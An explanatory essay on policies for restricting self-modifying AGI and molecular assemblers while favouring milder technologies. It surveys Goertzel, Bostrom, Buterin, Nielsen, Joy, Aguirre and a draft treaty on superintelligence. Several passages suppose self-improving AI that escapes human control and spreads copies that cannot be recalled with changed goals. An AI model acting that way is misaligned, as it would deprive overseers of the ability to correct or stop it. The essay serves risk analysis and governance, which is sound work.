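# Restricting self-modifying AGI and molecular assemblers while encouraging milder technologies

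## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some technologies, a few existing and others only proposed, could let a small group of people, or a machine with nobody in charge, cause worldwide damage. Two frequent examples are artificial intelligence that improves itself and machines that build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. Since about 2000, scientists, philosophers and technologists have debated a policy of restricting such technologies while encouraging milder ones.

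The policy consists of a list of technologies to restrict, a list of technologies to encourage, and a rule for assigning new technologies to one list or the other. Self-modifying AI and molecular assemblers head the first list. The second gives priority to technologies that make people and institutions more intelligent, on the theory that wiser people will cope better with dangerous inventions. Most of the difficulty is in the rule, because the lists cover only technologies people have already thought of.

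### Goertzel's six responses

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early version of this proposal in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). He uses "transcension" to mean a change in the nature of life and mind that technology brings about. He imagined a guardian AI that would watch the whole world and stop anyone from developing molecular assemblers or self-modifying AI, perhaps by scanning brains for the relevant thoughts. People would still work on cheap power and food, medicine, mathematics, music and art. Goertzel did not much like this world and tentatively preferred to let AI improve itself, but he thought the guardian might be the best option if nobody could work out soon enough where repeated self-improvement leads.

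He started from the premise that technology may one day make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth, and that someone then quite possibly would. He listed six responses, several of which involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

1. Renounce advanced technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged. Goertzel was highly sceptical. Most people will not give up technologies they enjoy, and a few abstainers will not change the course of the rest.
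2. Reform culture and psychology so that fewer people want to destroy others. He was highly sceptical here too, because he traced violence and paranoia to human biology, which education does not alter.
3. Develop technical and cultural safeguards. He found this somewhat plausible, but one technology that resists safeguarding would be enough to end everything, and he thought the approach could work only with surveillance of the entire planet.
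4. Change the human brain, by genetic engineering or direct modification, to weaken the destructive impulse. He counted this among the three likeliest to succeed, though he expected many people to refuse it.
5. Build AGIs that are less destructively irrational than people and give them primary power over the other dangerous technologies. This was also among his likeliest three, partly because a small group could do it without first persuading everyone else.
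6. Build AGIs that are smarter than people but do not improve themselves, and have them keep people away from destructive acts and dangerous technologies while research goes on very slowly. This is the guardian, and the last of his likeliest three.

Restricting some technologies while encouraging others is a form of renunciation limited to a few items, and it needs safeguards or a guardian to enforce it, so it does not match any single entry. Goertzel's objection to renunciation partly applies, because each small step towards a dangerous machine tends to be useful in its own right and somebody will want to take it. Still, giving up a few technologies is very different from giving up all of them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a general halt to technology unrealistic and, if it succeeded, a catastrophe in itself, but he saw good sense in forgoing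 particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply.

Even Goertzel's own essay leaves the status of intelligence-enhancing technology less settled than the policy suggests. He names intelligence-enhancing biotechnology, along with AGI and molecular nanotechnology, as something a limited class of people might keep to themselves and use to police everyone else. His guardian would also block the creation of any being whose intelligence rivals its own. Yet he hopes a network pooling the thoughts of people and AI could give the world more rational institutions. His proposal would therefore encourage technology that makes institutions smarter but may restrict technology that makes individuals much smarter.

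### What the terms mean

People use "AGI" to mean different things, so a law forbidding it would need a clear definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured AI against a well-educated adult. They divided intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and adapted psychological tests designed for people, with tasks such as stating the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, recalling the gist of a film, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback alone. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, used "AGI" for AI that exceeds people in all intellectual tasks, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026)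 rejects most of the popular definitions, partly on the ground that human thinking is not general.

A self-modifying AGI could change its own code, its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) or its goals, and so its abilities. Simple forms of self-modification already exist. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The polymorphic virus, a malicious program that rewrites its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, is at the bottom. Higher up, a system improves within a fixed procedure, as when a program searches for better neural network designs, and the gains taper off. At the top, a system improves its own ability to improve, with no obvious limit. The paper reports that no deployed system had convincingly reached the top as of July 2026.

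Some experimental systems already rewrite parts of themselves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers one example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that edits its own implementation, tests each change, and keeps an archive of varied versions that later ones can branch from.

In recursive self-improvement, each improved AI system makes the next improvement, with less and less human work. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the modification, and uses the revised system for the next round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes improvement against a fixed outside test, which converges, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement.

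The self-improvement loop can extend beyond a single program. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that capable machines could help design more capable successors, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this can happen through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers working together. A company could be well into this process without owning any program that rewrites itself, so a ban on "AI that changes its own code" would not cover it.

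A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that builds objects by placing molecules one by one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces a passage in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler pictured a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape supplies the instructions, conveyors bring in the molecules, and the arm moves each piece into position, where a chemical reaction bonds it to the rest. Drexler expected the work to go fast, since a fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second. The paper also records his later comparison of the assembler to a factory robot whose tools resemble single-shot staplers, each loaded with a few atoms. With the right tape and materials, an assembler could build another assembler.

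A nanofactory would do this kind of work from a fixed spot. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, wrote that further study had shown tiny self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He proposed factories of desktop size and larger, and estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could turn simple chemicals into 10 kilograms of products, such as a stack of laptops, in hours or less. Both machines remain proposals. Such a factory could presumably make another factory if its owner wanted one, but it could not move around and consume plants. That shifts the worry from a runaway accident towards deliberate misuse, which is also what worries Peterson and colleagues about advanced nanotechnology.

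### Four features that make a technology dangerous

People most fear assemblers' ability to copy themselves, because a single release could be enough to cause a disaster. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's 1986 warning that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could outcompete real bacteria and destroy the living world within days. Drexler added that this holds if nobody has prepared, a condition that retellings tend to omit.

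The cheaper a destructive technology is, the more people can try to use it. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have locked those materials away. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the penalty, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

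Self-copying and ease of production also make each other more dangerous. Bostrom considers what would happen if a semi-skilled team of five could build a weapon in a year. If the team could make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a germ that spreads on its own and kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to last no more than a few years.

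Another feature is the balance between attack and defence. Delaying a weapon helps if a defence is on its way. Bostrom allows that for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, no protective technology may be possible, and in that case delay only postpones the exposure. The remaining feature is irreversible harm. This covers both the damage itself, with extinction as the extreme case, and the knowledge behind it, because, as Bostrom puts it, "we can invent but we cannot un-invent."

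The four features give quite different results for a power reactor, a vaccine laboratory, a free-roaming assembler and a self-modifying AGI.

| | Copies itself | Cheap to make | Attack easier than defence | Harm beyond undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | No | No; it needs a large plant and scarce fuel | Not as a reactor, but yes if its materials end up in a bomb | A contaminated region, perhaps for decades |
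| Vaccine laboratory | The laboratory no, the germs in it yes | Fairly; a small site and a few staff may do | Often; one release against the protection of whole populations | The deaths, though outbreaks usually end |
| Free-roaming assembler | Yes | After the first one, perhaps little more than raw materials | Unknown, and likely if nobody has prepared | Possibly the whole living world |
| Self-modifying AGI | Yes, as software, wherever there are computers to run it | Costly to develop, cheap to copy | Probably, while most computers remain insecure | Copies that nobody can recall, with goals that may have changed |

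These are rough judgements, and those in the bottom two rows can't be checked because no such machines exist. But they show why people have found reactors easier to tolerate than the other entries. Peterson and colleagues observe that nuclear weapons work is large enough for satellites to help monitor it, whereas a hostile biology project may need only a small laboratory and a few people.

Danger also varies within each row. An assembler that runs only on specially prepared chemicals is milder than one that can use leaves as raw material. An AGI that cannot modify its own weights or goals is milder than one that can, though it may still be dangerous. The rule would therefore have to distinguish between versions of the same technology, and somebody would have to choose the cut-off.

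### Two obstacles to sorting

A technology or finding is dual-use if it serves both harmless and harmful ends. The nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard conceived in 1933, is the basis of both reactors and bombs. Regulators can't restrict an idea for only one of its uses, so they can only restrict particular machines or materials, or the people who may use them. DNA synthesis machines are a current borderline case, because they help with ordinary biology but could also help someone make a pathogen. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could sell synthesis as a service, so that not everyone can buy a machine. This would restrict ownership of the machines while still encouraging use of the DNA they make.

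The other obstacle is timing, a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can control a technology easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

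Computer security shows how expensive it can be to change a technology once it is widely used. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. The industry built on other foundations anyway. Software and equipment worth trillions of dollars now depend on those foundations, and a clean replacement would mean starting again from the bottom. Replacing them would have been cheap early on, when few people could see how much would come to depend on them.

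Restricting a technology early can mean targeting a design that is soon outdated, as the history of assemblers shows. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and a partner institute sponsored work on safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* dates to 1999–2000, long before there was a machine to regulate. By then, the proposed design had already changed. Drexler's 1986 book featured self-copying assemblers, but his 1992 technical book featured desktop factories, so a law based on the 1986 book would have targeted a design that Drexler himself had set aside within six years.

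People have responded to the proposal in four main ways. Some would change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective technologies come first, a policy known as differential technology development. Some would prohibit superintelligence but keep AI tools that do bounded tasks under human direction. Others would have an AI guardian enforce the limits, an idea Goertzel explored, and a fourth group opposes restriction altogether. Much of their disagreement is about five questions of fact: whether anyone can tell self-modifying AI from the AI that would stay legal, whether inspectors can tell molecular assemblers from permitted nanotechnology and biology, whether intelligence-enhancing technologies are mild, whether past bans on technologies have held, and whether governments can enforce limits on AI now.

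## The case for changing the order in which technologies arrive

People who favour differential technology development usually accept that somebody will eventually build most useful machines. They want to delay the dangerous ones long enough for the protective ones to arrive first. A restriction can therefore help even if it fails in the end, which makes the policy easier to defend than a permanent ban.

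*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the idea its name. Bostrom doubted that anyone can permanently stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a destructive nanobot that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could kill everyone. Governments can still influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

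In biotechnology, changing the order meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent groups could make hostile replicators. Bostrom expected the replicators to be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against them, so he thought a period of vulnerability likely. He wanted states to limit the uses of assemblers during that period and to monitor compliance closely, though not necessarily to ban the machines. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he would have accepted force, including a pre-emptive strike.

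Bostrom, however, wanted superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, to come early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. A policy that restricts both self-modifying AI and assemblers therefore follows his 2002 advice on nanotechnology but not his advice on AI.

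Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguished dangers that grow with the length of exposure, such as asteroid strikes, from dangers that come with a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence. Waiting increases the total risk from the first kind, but it can make the transition safer if people use the time to prepare. People still disagree about how to weigh the two against each other.

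In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil rejected Bill Joy's call to abandon whole fields. He supported "fine-grained relinquishment", a form of selective relinquishment in which researchers give up particular dangerous lines of work and continue the rest. One of his examples came from the Foresight Institute's guidelines, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Kurzweil admitted that the hardest question is how narrow the restrictions should be. A broad rule would forbid useful medicine along with weapons, and developers could get around a very narrow one by making a slightly different weapon. Goertzel thought that selective relinquishment would need an AI to enforce it.

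### What a gap costs

Order matters because risk accumulates while a dangerous technology exists without a defence. Suppose, for illustration, that the technology arrives in year 20, its defence arrives in year 25, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the gap carries about a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. For a yearly chance *p* and a gap of *g* years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*.

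| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap in years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Delay the danger by five years | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Bring the defence forward by five years | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Bring both forward by five years | 15 | 20 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Halve the speed of everything | 40 | 50 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Double the speed of everything | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5% |

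Delaying a dangerous technology has the same effect as speeding up the defence against it, since both shorten the time the world is exposed to the danger without that defence. Slowing all technology by half nearly doubles the risk, because it doubles that time. Speeding up the defence does not help if the same research brings the danger forward by as many years.

The calculation leaves out whatever people do in the years before the danger arrives. Doubling the speed of everything would halve the gap, which seems to favour going faster, but it would also leave less time to set up treaties and inspection agencies, and ten years may be too few where twenty would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of catastrophe stays constant, though it would probably rise as the technology became cheaper and more people had it. At 10% a year, a five-year gap carries a 41% chance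 of catastrophe.

The case for delay makes a bigger assumption, which is that the defence will arrive at all. If it never does, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe compounds to 63% over a century, no matter when that century starts. Delay also achieves less if researchers need access to the dangerous technology to develop the defence, because delaying one then delays the other. Some AI companies say that safety research depends on access to advanced AI in this way.

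### Technologies that make other technologies safer

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's principle into advice for funders and regulators. Most efforts at responsible innovation had tried to shape one technology at a time. They started instead from climate policy, where low-emission technologies had shown that advancing one technology can reduce the harm from another. They argued that governments could do the same for synthetic biology and AI by identifying which technologies across a whole portfolio increase a given risk and which reduce it, then changing their relative timing.

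In a summary of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues define a risk-increasing technology as one that does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce such risks. Anders Sandberg, one of the five authors, gives examples of each in a chapter partly based on the paper (*Differential Technology Development*).

- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this for a fossil-fuel power station. Permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make unauthorised use harder. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, was slow to adopt them, and may have deliberately set the codes to zeros.
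- **Defensive technologies** reduce the danger and leave the dangerous technology as it is. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags, though one could say that these modify the car. A vaccine against an engineered virus is a cleaner case.
- **Substitute technologies** provide a similar benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, carried by a live virus. A vaccine without the virus could do the same job more safely.

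The proposal to restrict assemblers and self-modifying AI depends largely on having milder substitutes. A desktop nanofactory could replace a free-roaming assembler for most purposes, and AI that cannot rewrite itself might do most of what people want from AI that can. If these substitutes are nearly as good, fewer people have a reason to break the restrictions.

Sandberg also imagines histories in which technologies arrived in a different order. He sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines. If vaccines had come first, the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas might never have happened. He suggests that if space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living off the planet by the time nuclear war became possible. The vaccine example is more convincing because it requires only that one invention arrive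 earlier, while the rocket example also requires a space colony.

### When people can change the timing

The policy works only if people can foresee roughly what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Sandberg thinks foresight is easiest when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Making a germ more transmissible obviously creates a risk of accidents. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions or watch its effects, as they did in developing car safety.

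Delay is most likely to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. It tends to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. Sandberg adds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work openly and want grants, and businesses avoid legal trouble. Bans therefore suit a policy that needs only to delay a technology. According to a passage of the paper quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, an online discussion of it, delay may be difficult unless one developer, or a handful who coordinate, leads the field. International organisations perhaps have the most leverage over technologies that affect the global balance of power, according to the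 same passage.

By these tests, assemblers look easier to delay than AI for now. Nobody can build one, so few people have money at stake. But Bostrom pointed out that assemblers would need no rare isotopes and no large, easily identified plants, so this might change once somebody worked out how to make them. Advanced AI needs large facilities, but a great many people want it.

What Sandberg calls the unilateralist curse also worsens as the number of developers grows. Suppose that publishing a certain design would be a mistake, and that each of ten laboratories has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 40%, and with fifty laboratories it is 92%, even if all of them mean well. Acceleration has the opposite property, because a worthwhile vaccine project can still go ahead if nine funders mistakenly turn it down and a tenth pays for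 it.

This is one reason why Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones. Another is political, since researchers resist funding cuts but welcome new money. He grants that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are poor guides to acceleration, because each consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is a better guide. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% for every doubling of total shipments, and years of steady support made solar power competitive with fossil fuels. Early and neglected fields respond most to extra money, and he considers unglamorous work a good sign.

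Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets most of Sandberg's conditions. Everyone in the field knows that a powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, and the new encryption addresses that problem directly. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to put it in place before such a computer exists. For biotechnology, Sandberg suggests universal vaccines against whole classes of pathogen, and better screening of online DNA orders so that suppliers can catch dangerous sequences that are not on a list of known pathogens.

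Sandbrink and colleagues name ordinary policy tools: government research priorities, technology regulation, philanthropic funding of research and development, and corporate social responsibility measures. They describe the approach as only one lens for generating options that still need wider scrutiny. The first version of their paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), claims that the approach can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps the same three kinds of protective technology.

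### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought a version of the idea to a much larger audience in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto celebrating technology. Buterin agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he considered AI fundamentally different from other inventions and thought it needed unusual care. He called his position "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

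Buterin differs from Bostrom in favouring decentralisation. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he complained of plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". An AI guardian or a worldwide surveillance system would do this. Buterin would rather spread protective tools so widely that attacks become harder and nobody needs to run the world to prevent them.

The programme for his conference talk *The d/acc Vision* (2024) lists the technologies this approach favours, including cryptographic security, defences against disease, physical resilience, decentralised AI, neurotechnology, longevity, and tools for "public epistemics", which help large groups work out what is true. Disease defences and secure software fit the definition of a defensive technology well. Neurotechnology is harder to classify, since a device that improves thinking could serve any purpose its owner has.

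In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered what to do if dangerous AI arrived before the defences were ready. He would start with legal liability for harm from AI. He would accept a temporary limit on computing power only if liability seemed too weak. The limit might cut the world's available supply by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies to keep running. The authorisation would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured company or country.

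Such a pause would have to slow dangerous technologies more than it slowed defences against them. It would leave vaccine factories, air filters and emergency stockpiles largely unaffected, but work on securing software would stop if it relied on AI by then. A two-year pause called too early could also end before anybody knew which defences to build.

Buterin is optimistic partly because newer technology has often fixed problems that older technology caused, such as smog. But in those cases people had years to notice the damage and respond, and they might not have that time with a self-copying assembler or a hostile superintelligence. Buterin partly answers this objection by being willing to treat AI as an exception, though this means giving up some of the decentralisation he wanted.

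### Deciding which technologies are protective

The physicist Michael Nielsen is sympathetic to the aim but doubts that people can identify protective technologies reliably. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a missile shield looks defensive but might make the country behind it more willing to strike first. Nuclear missiles that can survive an attack and retaliate are terrible weapons, yet their purpose is to deter attacks. Bostrom later described some forms of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as dangerous, while others consider it one remedy for global warming. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who immunises his own side and releases the disease, though Nielsen still thinks vaccines are protective on balance.

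He found that thoughtful people often disagree about whether one of these technologies is defensive or offensive, even though each side thinks the answer is obvious. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with advanced AI, but they might also let a company or government influence what people think.

Bostrom's 2002 list supports the objection. Besides superintelligence, he recommended vigorously pursuing surveillance because it would help governments enforce regulations. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He also suspects that few people in 2024 would have considered work on superintelligence protective, and he wonders whether opinion follows whichever danger people are discussing. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI.

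Earlier forecasts were often worse. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Sandberg recounts that in the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that forecasting is unreliable but not hopeless. He considers it fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and that a new long-lasting poison is bad. He also thinks people disagree less about what would make a technology safer than about whether it is worth having. Nielsen accepts that the distinction is often clear for existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, but says the long-run effects of new ones are hard to judge. He recommends regular, independent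 evaluations from varied sources and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

With those precautions the policy is still useful, but for a narrower range of technologies. It fits DNA screening and quantum-safe encryption, whose protective effects are direct and easy to check. Sandberg himself says the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. Technologies that make people and institutions more intelligent are among the most general-purpose, so this reasoning gives only weak support for encouraging them above all others.

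### When protection speeds up the danger

Even a correct forecast may not help if the protective and dangerous technologies come from the same research. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). AI for biology is a current example. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), AI tools identify promising vaccine candidates and could help researchers produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new pandemic threat, but the same algorithms could help someone design a pathogen or a toxin.

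In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a similar problem with whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks as that brain does. Research on emulation might first produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's mind. People who preferred emulation as the safer route could then end up hastening the AI they feared. Nielsen thinks it plausible that some research meant to make AI safer has already sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

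This objection weakens the policy but does not defeat it, because research only has to bring the defence forward by more than it brings the danger forward. In the worked example, suppose that research brings the defence forward by five years and the danger by two. The danger then arrives in year 18 and the defence in year 20, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 4.9% to 2.0%. Screening DNA orders also helps, because it obstructs a person who has designed a pathogen without restricting the software that vaccine designers use.

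Some dangers may have no safe order of arrival. Nielsen calls simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage "recipes for ruin", and he calls a recipe dominant if it is extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. He considers easily made, hard-to-stop self-copying machines a plausible example. If he is right, a temporary restriction on free-roaming assemblers would have to become permanent, and the policy would lose its main advantage over a ban.

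### Who pays for the defence

Companies already make many products safer without any special policy. Nielsen gives the example of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several Comets crashed, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets, because crashes are visible and passengers avoid aircraft that crash. Companies have much less incentive to improve safety when the harm falls on outsiders, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. A company that sells a dangerous biological tool may never lose a customer even if the tool causes a pandemic, so governments or philanthropists will have to pay for much of the defence.

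Economists have modelled parts of the problem. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a risky new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it does to society. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally does not fix this, which is an argument for restricting some uses more than others. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, by Joshua Gans, gives less support to restriction. It models two competing lines of research and finds that making developers liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. However, the best approach in the model depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefit, and liability does little after a catastrophe that leaves no one able to sue or pay damages.

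Rival states are a harder problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state refrains from using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Restraint is less dependable between bitter, well-matched rivals, who are also the most likely to want the technology.

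Nielsen still thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too readily. He observes that people are right to have locks on their houses, even though locks will not stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or considerably delayed some reactor technologies, without any law against them, by making them too expensive to develop. He also points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to match it. A delay that long would have been more than enough to close the gap in the worked example.

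## The case for prohibiting superintelligence and keeping AI tools

Differential technology development depends on a defence arriving eventually. Supporters of prohibition doubt that any defence would be good enough against a few technologies, so they want nobody to build those technologies until there is strong evidence that doing so is safe. They expect milder substitutes to limit the benefits lost.

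### Joy's argument for giving up knowledge

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this case in Wired magazine. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (which for him included intelligent machines) with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually took large-scale work. Joy expected the new technologies to require knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group or even one person could cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

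Self-replication would make this worse, since something that copies itself could keep doing damage, while a bomb explodes only once. Joy also expected companies to develop these technologies for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed most of the earlier weapons and could keep the results secret.

Joy did not believe that defences would solve the problem. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would protect the living world from hostile replicators, much as an immune system protects a body. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought that developing shields against any of the three technologies would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice left, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the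 pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's essay does not make clear whether he wanted people to abandon whole fields, as critics such as Kurzweil thought. He treated all three fields as dangerous, but he wrote of giving up "certain" technologies within them, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care. He did not say how to tell acceptable work from the rest.

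Joy did recognise that the harder it is to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that people have stopped. Inspectors could separate civilian from military nuclear work reasonably well, and could detect bomb tests by their radioactivity. The newer fields had no comparable division or signal. Joy proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, along with an ethical code under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and expose colleagues who did it. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended to other countries.

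Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely to come within 20 years. That period ended in 2020 without an assembler. He also thought computers might be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and later campaigners have mainly taken up this part of his worry.

### Aguirre's case for tool AI

Recent proposals are much narrower than Joy's. They target one kind of AI and leave genetic engineering and ordinary robotics alone. They also have a practical advantage that Joy did not expect, because developing the most advanced AI requires thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. In this respect, AI currently resembles nuclear weapons more than Joy's knowledge-only weapons.

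Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Many existing systems have one or two of these properties. A chess program plays better than any person but can do nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. A basic chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for a person to tell it what to do.

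Aguirre thinks this combination is what makes people so effective, and that a machine with all three properties could replace a person entirely, work hundreds of times faster, and improve itself. He expects that people could not understand or predict such a system, and so could not control it. Even if engineers solved the alignment problem (getting an AI to reliably do what people want), he would expect a few companies to gain enormous power and rival states to consider war.

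Aguirre's alternative is tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it avoids the full combination and people can control it to a degree that matches its capability. He argues that the benefits people usually want from AGI, such as new medicines, faster science and better education, do not require a machine that directs itself. Several tools can also work together with a person overseeing them. He accepts that tool AI would be disruptive but thinks governments could manage its risks as they manage those of other powerful technologies.

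He would restrict AGI in four ways.

- **Accounting.** Developers would measure and report the total computing they use to train and run their models, by a standard method that others could verify.
- **Hard caps.** One cap would limit the computing that goes into training a model, which roughly determines how capable it can become. Another would limit the computing that goes into running it, so that it could not operate too fast. The law would set both, and security features inside AI chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce them.
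- **Liability.** Developers of AI that combines all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.
- **Tiered regulation.** The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or released them, and weaker or more specialised systems would need less.

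The liability rule is meant partly to change what companies want to build. If autonomous, general and highly intelligent AI exposes its developer to ruinous lawsuits, a company has a commercial reason to leave out one of the three properties. The restrictions need not be permanent, and Aguirre would let humanity decide to build more independent systems once it had the science and institutions to do so safely.

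### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, draft a treaty prohibiting superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in every country, using economic sanctions if necessary.

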